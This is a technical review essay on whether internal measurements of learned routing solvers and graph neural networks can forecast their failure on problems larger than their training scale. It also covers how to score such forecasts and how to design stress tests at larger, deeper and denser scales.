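# Predicting from internal representations when a learned policy will fail beyond its training scale

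## Learned routing and graph-algorithm models, and what changes with scale

A learned policy is a rule for choosing the next action that a neural network acquires through training rather than from a programmer. Researchers have trained such policies to plan delivery routes, find shortest paths and imitate textbook algorithms, nearly always on small problems, because these take little computation to generate and solve. They then hope to use the networks on larger problems, where the networks often perform badly. A network can be almost perfect on new problems of the size it trained on and still break down on problems ten times larger, so testing it at the training size does not reveal the failure.

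We examine below whether measurements inside the network can give that warning, and whether they do so any better than running the network on harder problems. The *training scale* is the range of problem sizes, depths, densities and numerical values that a model was trained on, and the *target scale* is the larger range on which somebody wants to use it. Problems are *in-distribution* (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. A problem larger than those in training counts as OOD even if it otherwise resembles them.

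### Building a tour one city at a time

The travelling salesperson problem (TSP) asks for the shortest closed route that visits every city in a set exactly once. Most learned solvers train on instances whose cities are random points in a square. The problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every instance in a manageable time as the number of cities grows. Specialised programs such as Concorde can still solve quite large instances exactly, so the argument for learned solvers is that they could be faster and could spare experts the work of designing a new method for each variant.

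A learned policy builds the tour step by step. Given the cities and the partial tour so far, the network assigns a probability to each unvisited city, one city joins the tour, and the process repeats until none remain. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, write the probability of a whole tour as a product of these choices:

p(tour) = p(1st city) × p(2nd | 1st) × p(3rd | 1st, 2nd) × …

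A mask sets the probability of every visited city to zero, so the output is always a valid tour. The degree of failure is therefore how much longer the tour is than necessary. For example, the policy can skip a city while visiting its neighbors, then need a long detour to reach it at the end.

Papers usually measure route quality by the *optimality gap*, the percentage by which a route is longer than the best known one. A tour of length 10.3 where the best has length 10.0 has a gap of 3%. The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand at each customer and a limit on what a vehicle can carry, so a solution consists of several loops through the depot. The reference route for CVRP usually comes from a good heuristic rather than an exact solver, so some published gaps are negative.

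### Three routing models

Most of the routing evidence comes from three models, AM, POMO and LEHD. Each has an *encoder*, which turns the coordinates of the cities into vectors, and a *decoder*, which uses those vectors to choose the next city. Both consist of attention layers, which update each vector with a weighted mixture of the others. The models differ in whether most of these layers are in the encoder or the decoder, which determines how much the network recomputes after each move.

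AM, the Attention Model of Kool and colleagues, has a heavy encoder and a light decoder. Three encoder layers compute a 128-dimensional vector for each city once, before the tour begins. At each step, the decoder builds a context from the average of all the city vectors, the vector of the first city and the vector of the city just visited, then scores the unvisited cities against it. Only the last of these three vectors changes during the tour. The model is trained by reinforcement learning. It samples a tour, compares its length with that of a baseline tour, and raises the probability of the sampled choices if the sampled tour is shorter. The best earlier version of the model builds the baseline tour by always choosing the most likely city.

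*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) kept this design and changed the training. A closed tour has the same length whichever city it starts from, but a model that picks its own first city tends to learn to favour one starting city. POMO instead starts a tour from each of many cities and uses the average length of those tours as the shared baseline.

LEHD reverses the heavy-encoder, light-decoder layout by feeding a single encoder layer into a six-layer decoder (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*). At every step, the decoder recomputes the vectors of the starting city, the current city and all the unvisited cities, and drops the other visited cities. Reinforcement learning would take too much computation with this design because it needs complete tours before it can give a reward, so Luo and colleagues train the model by supervision on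 a million solved 100-city instances.

| Model | Encoder / decoder layers | Computed once | Recomputed at every step | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 3 / 1 | Full vectors for all cities | Context and mask | Reinforcement learning |
| POMO | 6 / 1 | Full vectors for all cities | Context and mask, for each starting city in parallel | Reinforcement learning from many starts |
| LEHD | 1 / 6 | Shallow first vectors | Vectors of start, current and unvisited cities | Supervised, on solved instances |

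Luo and colleagues think the layout explains why AM and POMO do poorly on large instances. The encoder computes its vectors only once, so the same vectors have to serve for every move, and with 1,000 cities each vector has to summarise relations to ten times as many neighbours as in training. POMO still did badly at large sizes when they trained it with supervised learning, which suggests that the training method is not the cause. LEHD and AM also train on rather different ranges of problem size, even when both are described as "trained on TSP-100". LEHD's decoder trains on segments of the solved tours, with lengths drawn uniformly from 4 to 100 cities, while the encoder of an AM trained on 100-city problems only processes inputs of 100 cities.

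Published gaps can reflect search as well as the learned policy. POMO normally builds tours from many starting cities on eight flipped and rotated copies of the map, then keeps the best one. LEHD can use extra time to remove and rebuild parts of its route. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) turned all of this off and had each model build one tour, choosing the most likely city at each step, which is a fairer test of what the policy itself has learned.

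### Message passing, and two algorithms by hand

The other main body of evidence comes from graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which edges join in pairs, and a graph neural network keeps a vector at each node. In one round of *message passing* every node receives a message from each neighbour, merges the messages and updates its own vector. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out the general form, which in slightly simplified notation is

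new hᵢ = U( hᵢ , merge over neighbours j of M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ) )

where hᵢ is the vector at node i and eᵢⱼ describes the edge, for instance its length. M and U are small trained networks that all nodes share. The merging may be a sum, an average or a maximum. Because every node uses the same M and U, the network runs without modification on 5 nodes or on 5,000. Nothing crashes at the larger scale; the answers may simply be wrong.

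Models are often trained on two algorithms. *Breadth-first search* finds every node reachable from a source. In each round, it marks a node as reached if any neighbour was reached by the end of the previous round. *Bellman-Ford* finds the shortest distance from the source to each node. The source starts at distance 0 and every other node at infinity. In each round, a node takes the smallest of its current distance and, for each neighbour, that neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. The algorithm also records each node's *predecessor*, the neighbour just before it on the best route found so far.

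An example graph has five nodes, S, A, B, C and D, with S as the source. Its edges are S–A (length 4), S–B (length 1), A–B (length 2), A–C (length 1) and C–D (length 3).

| Round | Reached so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | S, A, B | 4 via S | 1 via S | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | S, A, B, C | 3 via B | 1 via S | 5 via A | ∞ |
| 3 | all | 3 via B | 1 via S | 4 via A | 8 via C |
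| 4 | all | 3 via B | 1 via S | 4 via A | 7 via C |

Breadth-first search finishes in three rounds. Bellman-Ford needs four because it doesn't find the lower-weight route to A, through B, until round 2. The improvement then spreads one edge per round, reaching C in round 3 and D in round 4. A fifth round changes nothing, and the algorithm stops.

Each row follows from the row above by the kind of step a graph network takes. Each node sends its neighbours a message containing its own distance plus the edge length, takes the minimum of the messages it receives, and updates its distance if that minimum is smaller. In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) compare the formulas for Bellman-Ford and a graph network, and point out that flipping the signs turns the minimum into the maximum that these networks commonly use. A very simple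 network whose only nonlinear operation is that maximum can simulate Bellman-Ford. So a trained network can fail on a large graph even if its design can represent the algorithm. It may have learned some other rule that agrees with Bellman-Ford on small graphs.

### Why networks that imitate algorithms belong here

Neural networks trained to imitate Bellman-Ford are useful here because the algorithm supplies the correct answer after every round as well as at the end. Researchers call these intermediate answers *hints*. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce them one step at a time. Each row of the table in the example above is a hint. If a network matches the hints through round 2 but leaves C at 5 in round 3, the mistake happened at C in round 3.

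Individual mistakes are harder to identify in routing. When a 1,000-city tour comes out 20% too long, an exact solver can supply the best tour, but comparing the two does not show which of the thousand choices added the extra length. The first departure from the best tour may add almost none, and after it the best tour no longer shows which next move is best. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, collected 30 textbook algorithms with their hints. They left out NP-hard problems for a related reason, which was that they wanted to generate correct outputs reliably for large inputs. Their standard test trains on 16 nodes and evaluates on 64.

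Knowing when a mistake occurred has already proved useful. Mirjanić and colleagues compared a network's predecessor choices with those of Bellman-Ford and found that nearly all the wrong final choices had been right in an earlier round. Bellman-Ford itself never abandons a correct predecessor. Scoring only the final answers could not have distinguished this network from one that never found the right route.

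Training a model on hints, as opposed to checking it against them, is of doubtful benefit. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, got higher OOD scores without hints on 22 of the 30 algorithms with one common type of network. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports perfect OOD results on several graph algorithms for a design that forces node states into discrete categories, while *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes recurrent networks that match every hint in training and still fail on large graphs.

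### Four things that grow

A graph problem can become larger in at least four ways. It can have more nodes, more edges at each node (a higher *degree*), more steps before the answer is complete, or larger values that build up along the way, such as distances in Bellman-Ford. A node's degree sets how many messages it must merge at once. *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction between graph size, graph diameter and edge weights.

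Two graphs can match on the first of these and differ on all the others. For example, suppose two graphs each have 16 nodes, and every edge has length 0.5. In one graph, every pair of nodes is connected. In the other, the nodes are connected in a line, and the start node is at one end.

| | Every pair joined | A line |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16 | 16 |
| Degree | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| Rounds until Bellman-Ford settles | 1 | 15 |
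| Largest distance | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The line would be far outside the training scale of a network trained only on graphs like the left-hand one, even though it has the same number of nodes and no edge is longer than before.

Common test sets change the number of nodes and the average degree together. The usual way to generate a random graph is to join each pair of nodes with a fixed probability p, which gives an average degree of (n − 1)p for n nodes. With p at one half, going from 16 nodes to 64 raises the average degree from 7.5 to 31.5, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. Mahdavi and colleagues separated the two by using graphs in which every node has the same degree. One test set doubled the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and kept the degree at 4, and another kept 32 nodes and doubled the degree to 8. Accuracy fell more with the added nodes for some algorithms and more with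 the higher degree for others.

*SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) instead lowers the edge probability p as the graph grows, so that the average degree increases only logarithmically with n. It also adds graphs with quite different shapes. On breadth-first search with 1,600 nodes, one of the paper's networks got 98.9% of nodes right on random graphs but 40.3% on flat, mesh-like ones. Paths across a mesh are much longer, so the number of steps is a likely cause, although the two kinds of graph also differ in other ways.

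Benchmarks often give the network the number of rounds the true algorithm took and stop it there, but a user who has not run the algorithm does not have this number. In *KNARsack* (2025), an ordinary network that fills in the table of values for a packing problem predicts too low once the true accumulated values exceed those in training. It also does poorly when the only change is to multiply the item values by ten.

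In routing, several of these factors change together and are hard to separate. Attention connects each city to all the others, so the number of vectors to weigh grows with the number of cities. The number of choices also grows, and the cities get closer together because the square stays the same size.

### Looking inside the network

An *internal representation* is the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. In AM, these are the 128 numbers for each city, and in a graph network, they are the vector at each node after each round. Three tools for examining these numbers come up repeatedly.

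A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that somebody trains to read a chosen property from the representation while the network itself stays frozen. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, asked whether a weighted sum of the numbers could recover the distance between two cities. Raw coordinates fail this test, because distance is not a linear function of them, so a success means that the network has computed something. It does not mean that the network uses the result when it picks a city. (The CLRS benchmark uses "probe" in an unrelated sense, for a data field in an algorithm's record.)

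A researcher using a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require this. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a large dictionary of possible features, using only a few at a time. This restriction tends to make each feature respond to one recognisable thing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) fitted one to a routing model, with four times as many features as the original vector had numbers and a tenth of them allowed to be active at a time. Some features were active for cities on the outer boundary of the map, others for dense clusters. A person still has to examine and name the features, and the paper describes its evidence as mainly correlational.

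*Ablation* removes or flattens part of a model's computation to test directly whether the model uses it. Askari and colleagues replaced the current city's vector with an average over many problems at the same step, which removes only the information specific to that problem, and measured how far the probability of the original next choice fell. A large fall shows that the choice depended on that vector. However, the averaged vector may be unlike any the decoder was trained on, and this may explain part of the fall.

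## What counts as predicting a failure, and how to score the prediction

Suppose a company wants to use a routing model trained on 100-city problems to solve 1,000-city ones. A researcher reports that a measurement inside the network "predicts" failure at that size. How much this helps the company depends on when the researcher took the measurement and on which problems, because papers use "predict" for at least four different claims.

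### Four kinds of claim

An *advance forecast* uses only measurements on training-scale problems and is made before the target-scale results are known. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, define a suitable measurement, a *marker*, as a function that takes a trained network and in-distribution data and returns a single value that may indicate failure elsewhere. They call this use of markers prognosis, whereas diagnosis identifies a condition that already exists. An advance forecast can help somebody choose between models before any target-scale problems are available. It is also the hardest claim to support, because the cause of failure on large inputs may not be detectable on small ones.

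A *target-input check* runs the network on target-scale problems whose correct answers are unknown and examines its internals. A delivery company that has next month's 1,000-stop maps but no good routes for them could do this. The check can support a decision about those maps and others like them, but it doesn't show that 100-city data would have been enough to predict the failure. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for image classifiers. Many earlier methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled images of the target kind. The paper's own score compares the parts of a network that handle each class across different styles of image, without using the target style. Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. The study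 tested changes in image style, so its result isn't evidence about changes in problem size.

A *runtime alarm* monitors the internals while the network solves one problem. For example, it could track the distances that a graph network stores at its nodes and stop the run once they exceed the largest value seen in training. The alarm can use everything up to the current step, and it can justify abandoning the run or switching to a slower exact solver. It comes too late to help decide whether to adopt the model.

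In an *after-the-fact explanation*, the researcher first finds out which models failed, then compares their internals with those of the models that did not, and reports a difference. That difference may suggest a cause, a repair or a marker to try on new models, but finding it this way does not show that it would have predicted the failures. A network has thousands of internal numbers and a study may have only a few dozen models, so some of those numbers will separate the two groups by chance.

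Papers often present after-the-fact explanations as forecasts. In the experiments behind *Neural Coherence* (2025), the activation statistic that tracked out-of-distribution performance varied from one setting to another. When one statistic lost its correlation, switching to a different statistic or layer restored it. The paper concludes that no single statistic is enough. Anyone who can choose the statistic and layer after seeing the results will probably find a combination that correlates with performance, so forecasters have to fix both beforehand.

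### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast should name the trained model and not just its architecture. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained Transformers to add numbers of length up to 16, alongside related tasks of length up to 32. Accuracy on additions of length 17 to 32 varied considerably across five random seeds, which changed only the starting weights. A forecast based on the architecture alone can therefore give the share of runs that will fail, but not whether a particular user's model will be one of them.

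The forecast also has to specify the shift, and "larger graphs" is too vague. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained two-layer Transformers to work out which nodes can reach each other in random 20-node graphs. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of that type. When the graphs still had 20 nodes but consisted of two separate chains, or of two separate groups in which every pair of nodes was joined, the share they got completely right fell to nearly zero.

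Predicting failure also requires a threshold for what counts as failure. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* cites published results for three networks that run breadth-first search on random 800-node graphs. They get 98 to 99% of nodes right, but under 5% of graphs entirely right. A forecast that these networks will fail is therefore wrong if scored by node accuracy but correct if scored by whole-graph accuracy. Researchers should also set the threshold before they examine a network's internals. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models that differed only in seed, and three were clearly worse than the rest. It separated the eight by quality before measuring how readable their internals were, because broken models "can be deceptively legible".

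Finally, a forecast can concern whether a model fails, at what size or step it fails, or on which instances, and each needs a different score. For whether models fail, the usual test is how well a marker ranks many models. For the size or step, the score is the distance between the predicted and actual values. For instances, the fair test is whether the marker is worse on the problems that go wrong, with the model and problem size held fixed. A marker that gives one number per model can't separate instances, however well it ranks models. A ranking like the one Banerjee and colleagues produce can identify the best of 48 models, but it doesn't show whether that model is good enough.

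*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) provides a good example of the format, a long table of registered forecasts about attention networks on larger problems. Many give a problem size, an accuracy threshold, a number of seeds and the odds, and each is marked as a hit, a miss or not scored. One gave 85% odds that a comparison network, trained on at most 16 statements about family relations, would score below 90% on 256 statements. It scored 78.1%, so the forecast was a hit. Another used small errors in a network's learned scores to forecast how its accuracy at picking the top item from a set would fall as the set grew. The predicted accuracies were within 0.7 points of the measured ones, well inside the allowed margin of 2. But the forecast also gave a range for the set size at which accuracy would drop to 50%, and the actual size was outside that range, so the whole forecast counts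 as a miss.

Some forecasts turn out to be untestable. One of Mohsenvand's concerned an attention head, a component that does one attention calculation, but no head of the required kind existed. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* also includes a prediction about what would happen when a search stalled, but its models never stalled. For most of its predictions, that paper lists the result that would have refuted them. Listing these results is useful because it forces the forecaster to check that they could occur.

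### The baselines an internal measure must beat

Examining a network's internals takes work, so it should give us information beyond what is already available, most obviously ID accuracy. Among models that all score close to 100%, ID accuracy is easy to beat because it can barely rank them. Chou and colleagues found a harder test in 20 image architectures that each come with two published sets of weights, the newer set having the higher ID accuracy. Where the older weights scored higher on two measures of how the network arranges images of each class, they also did better on classes absent from training, so the internal measures correctly identified the better set when ID accuracy did not.

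Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that the architecture and training settings are a tougher baseline. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they used a Transformer's attention patterns on in-distribution data to predict which of two rules for classifying strings of parentheses it would follow out of distribution. They scored predictors by *AUROC*, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

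| Information used | Held-out models, chosen at random | Held-out models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One readable attention pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

(Weight decay is a training setting that keeps a network's weights small.) Anyone who had already tested many models with the same settings could have done better than 0.88 without looking inside the network. Without the left-hand baseline, that score would look like a strong argument for examining attention. The internal measures were useful only when the settings were new, where they did moderately well, though on just six combinations of settings. They could also help distinguish models that differ only in seed, which a list of settings can't do.

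Problem size alone is the most important baseline when the forecast concerns instances or breaking points. Learned solvers usually get worse as problems grow, and many internal quantities, such as a sum over a node's neighbours, also rise with size. In a test set of mixed sizes, any such quantity will correlate with failure, even if it adds nothing to the node count. Comparing problems of equal size removes this effect. The 20-node chains show that size doesn't account for every failure, since a rule based on node count would have predicted success on all of them.

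Probes also need an untrained network as a control. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* describes an attempt to test whether a trained network was counting by using a probe to read the step number from its state. An untrained network's state already encoded the step number, so the probe could not show whether the trained network was counting.

### How often an alarm is right

Imagine an internal sign that appears in 70% of the models that fail at the target scale, and also in 10% of the sound ones. Somebody finds the sign in a model and wants to know how likely it is to fail. The answer depends on how common failure is, and medical statisticians have a formula for it, which *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives from Bayes' theorem:

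share of alarms that are right = s × f / ( s × f + w × (1 − f) )

Here s is the share of failing models that the sign flags, w is the share of sound models it wrongly flags, and f is the share of all models that fail. In one experiment in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, 6 of 23 training runs (about 26%) failed. The table compares that rate with a failure rate of 5%.

| Per 1,000 models | 6 in 23 fail | 5% fail |
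|---|---|---|
| Failing models | 261 | 50 |
| Failing models with the sign | 183 | 35 |
| Sound models with the sign | 74 | 95 |
| Alarms that are right | 71% | 27% |
| Models without the sign that fail anyway | 11% | 2% |

The sign is equally good in both columns, but nearly three in four alarms in the right-hand column are false. People often miss this. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that comes back positive for about 86% of patients with prostate cancer. That figure describes only people who already have the cancer, so it doesn't mean that someone who tests positive almost certainly has it.

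Research on failure prediction is prone to the same mistake, because researchers need plenty of failures to study and may choose tasks and settings that produce them. If half the models in a study fail, alarms from the same sign are right 87.5% of the time. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, since it compares failing models with sound ones regardless of how many there are of each. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating the 70% and the 10% as fixed properties of a test, as medicine usually does. That is riskier with networks, given how far the AUROC of Li and colleagues dropped on unseen settings.

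A sign that is right 27% of the time can still be useful. In the 5% column, thoroughly stress-testing only the 130 flagged models would cover 35 of the 50 failures, but rejecting all 130 would discard 95 sound models.

### What zero failures allows

Sometimes a training method produces no failures at all. One variant in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* failed in 0 of 23 runs, and it would be easy to read this as a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that 23 independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)²³. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

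p = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.12

so a method that fails about one time in eight would still produce a clean record like this in roughly one experiment out of twenty. This is the one-sided 95% limit, and the two-sided version is 15%. A common shortcut divides 3 by the number of runs, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30. Getting the one-sided limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

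The limit is for the next training run by the same method, tested on the same graphs. For a single model that has already been picked, the same formula applies, but the count is the number of independently drawn target-scale problems that model has solved. In both cases, the tests need to include the kinds of problem on which a model might fail, because a model that fails on deep graphs can pass any number of tests on shallow ones.

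### Prediction as a test of interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what a network's internals do, but it has no agreed way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They use "predictive" in the scientific sense of making claims about what will happen under stated conditions that can turn out wrong, rather than the machine-learning sense in which any model output is a prediction.

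Their main reason is that several explanations usually fit the same data. Suppose a translation model trains on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that helps to choose the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men, and we can't tell which from that data. The two explanations differ only on new text, such as a sentence about a female doctor. A shortcut that agrees with Bellman-Ford on small graphs creates the same ambiguity.

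Lee and colleagues also want researchers to commit to one specific quantity. "The geometry of the representation changes" could mean a change in the angle between two sets of features, in the number of dimensions the vectors occupy or in the distance between groups, and each implies a different forecast. They judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three of their standards. They rate attention patterns as failing all three, but their rating on prediction seems too harsh, because Li and colleagues predicted the behaviour of unseen models from attention, though only on small artificial tasks.

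An accurate predictor may still explain nothing. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. One type of attention pattern predicted that a model would follow a particular rule, but flattening the attention in models with that pattern made them follow the rule more closely, so the pattern was weakening the behavior it predicted. Li and colleagues accept this because they regard prediction as a worthwhile goal in itself, and they compare their approach to genetics, where a correlation can be informative before anyone knows the mechanism. Chou and colleagues likewise point out that doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before they had mapped the biology.

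Prediction is therefore a one-sided test of an explanation. If an explanation implies that a model will handle 1,000 nodes and the model fails, something in the explanation is wrong. If the model succeeds, the explanation may still be wrong, as one that attributed the rule to the attention pattern would have been. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model can use the sign even if the explanation is wrong, provided the sign has worked on similar models. But a correlation alone gives no reason to expect the sign to keep working on a new architecture or a new kind of problem, and a repair based on a sign that isn't the cause could make the model worse.

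## Stress testing a model on larger, deeper and denser problems

The most direct way to find out whether a model can handle 1,000-city problems is to run it on some and score the results. A *stress test* does this with problems deliberately larger or harder than those in training. It requires no theory of what happens inside the network. It is also another baseline for internal measurements, which could improve on it by giving a warning earlier or with fewer resources, or by predicting failures on problems that the test left out.

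### Designing the test

A single set of large problems can show that a model fails but reveals little about why, because node count, degree, depth and values usually grow together. It is better to start with tests that change one of these at a time. For example, a graph network trained on small graphs with four edges at each node can be tested on two larger graphs that both have 64 nodes and four edges per node. In the first, the edges join random pairs, and nearly every node is within about five steps of the source. In the second, the nodes form a ring, each connected to the nearest two on either side, and the farthest node is 16 steps away. A model that solves the first graph and fails on the second has trouble with depth, since the node count and degree are the same. Values are even easier to isolate. Multiplying every edge length by ten multiplies all the Bellman-Ford distances by ten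 but leaves the correct predecessors unchanged, so any new errors in the predecessors come from the larger numbers.

A similar method works for routing. In the usual unit square, 1,000 random cities are about 3.2 times closer together than 100 are. To test the effect of spacing alone, we can shrink a 100-city map to 0.32 of its width. The best order of visits stays the same, so the test needs no new reference answer. If the model does badly on the shrunken map, crowding is probably part of the reason it does badly at 1,000 cities.

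The next step is to test combinations of changes, because two changes can do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. Testing every combination of four factors at three levels would take 81 test sets. A plan that needs fewer is to test each factor alone, then all of them together at the target scale, then any pairs that seem likely to interact. If the question is about a training method, the tester should repeat these tests on models trained from several seeds. Published comparisons of routing models often skip this step. Askari and colleagues, for example, tested the weights each model's developers had released, so part of any difference between two designs could be due to chance in training.

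As with forecasts, the tester has to set the failure threshold before the test. Luo and colleagues measured LEHD's optimality gap on 1,000-city problems twice, and got 3.17% on a set of 128 problems and 3.09% on a set of 1,000. Someone who chose a threshold of 3.1% after seeing these results could report either a pass or a failure, depending on which result they cited. The result of a simple hand-written rule is a less arbitrary threshold, since a network that does worse than the rule is of little use at that size.

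### Extrapolating from smaller sizes

Large tests take a lot of compute, so testers may run a few medium-sized ones and extrapolate. Luo and colleagues tested several solvers trained on 100-city problems at four sizes, with 10,000 problems at 100 cities and 128 at each larger size. The last two columns below show predictions for 1,000 cities from a straight line through two of the earlier results. BQ is another solver that recomputes its vectors as the tour grows, and POMO was run with its usual extra search.

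| Model | 100 cities | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Line through 100 and 200 | Line through 200 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEHD | 0.58% | 0.86% | 1.56% | 3.17% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| BQ | 0.58% | 0.90% | 1.83% | 3.97% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| POMO | 0.13% | 1.53% | 22.19% | 40.57% | 12.7% | 56.6% |

For LEHD, the line through the first two results is almost exactly right, but this looks like luck. Adding the 500-city result makes the prediction worse, and the same method is wrong by a factor of three for POMO. The first two results also don't show that a straight line is the right shape. A power curve through them predicts 2.2% for LEHD and about 440% for POMO. A reader with only the first two columns could reasonably have concluded that POMO was deteriorating much faster than LEHD, but could not have said how bad either would get.

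LEHD and BQ perform almost equally well on problems with up to 200 cities. Luo and colleagues also ran them on TSPLIB, a collection of maps mostly from practical applications. On its 22 maps with more than 1,000 cities, the average gap was 11.3% for LEHD and 42.6% for BQ, a much larger difference than the first two columns would suggest.

### How far learned solvers get

Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2021), in *Learning TSP Requires Rethinking Generalization*, were among the first to study size systematically. They trained networks mostly on maps of 20 to 50 cities, then tested them on 1,280 maps at each of twenty sizes from 10 to 200. The baseline was furthest insertion, a rule that repeatedly takes the city farthest from the partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least length. Several designs performed equally well within the training range but differed outside it. For example,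 summing the messages from neighbouring cities worked as well as taking their maximum at 20 to 50 cities, but on larger maps it did worse than exchanging no messages at all. Of the models they compared across training sizes, only the one trained on 100 cities beat furthest insertion at 200. Training on 200-city maps didn't help with the computation they had.

Learned models for vehicle routing had the same problem. Falkner and Schmidt-Thieme (2023), in *Too Big, so Fail?*, compared models trained on 100 customers with the savings heuristic, which starts with a separate route for each customer and keeps merging the two routes that save the most distance. The models roughly matched the heuristic at 200 customers but did clearly worse at 500 or more. Extra search helped little on problems more than twice the training size. To fix this, they used the network only to rebuild parts of a route plan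 that were about as large as its training problems.

In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed an evaluation around generalization and found that many neural solvers lost to very simple rules, including nearest neighbour, which always goes to the closest unvisited city. They conclude that the usual way of testing neural solvers is too optimistic.

Better designs have smaller gaps on larger problems, though. *Purity Law for Generalizable Neural TSP Solvers* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested INViT, a solver that considers only nearby cities at each step. After training on 100 cities, it had gaps of 2.6% at 100 cities, 7.4% at 1,000, 9.4% at 5,000 and 7.5% at 10,000. AM, also trained on 100 cities, had a gap of 80.6% at 5,000. *LRM-1B* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a billion-parameter network on 16 kinds of vehicle routing problem with 50 to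 200 customers. The network's average gap was 2.9% at 100 customers and 4.9% at 300, while five earlier networks had gaps of 8.6 to 10.0% at 300. The earlier networks had trained on at most 100 customers, so some of the improvement may come from the larger training problems rather than the larger network.

Some recent work avoids extrapolation by continuing to train at the target size. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model trained on small solved problems and refines it on large unsolved ones, using only route length as feedback. The paper applies this method to problems of up to 10,000 nodes, and at short run times it beats the other solvers tested. But training at one large size doesn't guarantee success at a larger one. In the vehicle routing tests in *Scale-Net* (Liu, Cao and colleagues), the version tuned for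 1,000 nodes was 1.1% better than a conventional solver at that size, but 3.5% worse at 2,000 nodes and 10.7% worse at 3,000. A version tuned for 3,000 nodes was 1.1% better at 3,000.

### Seven kinds of map

Askari and colleagues changed both map size and layout, testing models trained on uniform 100-city maps on 500-city maps in seven layouts, with extra search turned off. In an explosion map, for example, cities have moved outward from a point and left a hole, while in an implosion map they have moved toward a point.

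| Layout, 500 cities | LEHD | AM | POMO | LEHD trained on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.6% | 21.0% | 34.0% | 1.4% |
| Clustered | 5.4% | 51.8% | 43.5% | 1.9% |
| Expansion | 2.7% | 18.3% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Explosion | 2.1% | 18.8% | 33.1% | 1.9% |
| Grid | 1.8% | 21.1% | 26.9% | 1.3% |
| Implosion | 3.8% | 34.1% | 33.0% | 1.3% |
| Mixed | 2.3% | 21.3% | 35.7% | 1.7% |

On uniform maps of the training size, POMO had a smaller gap than AM (0.85% against 4.35%), but at 500 cities AM was better on five of the seven layouts. The reversal was larger in vehicle routing. POMO had a smaller gap than LEHD at 100 customers (3.0% against 4.2%), but at 1,000 customers its gap was 302% and LEHD's was 4.0%.

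The last column shows that a model with a small advantage at the training size can do worse on larger problems. Askari and colleagues retrained LEHD on clustered maps, which made it slightly worse on uniform 100-city maps (0.85% instead of 0.57%). At 1,000 cities, the retrained version was clearly better on both uniform maps (1.8% against 3.2%) and clustered ones (2.8% against 9.6%). Askari and colleagues hypothesize that it learned to treat groups of cities as smaller subproblems.

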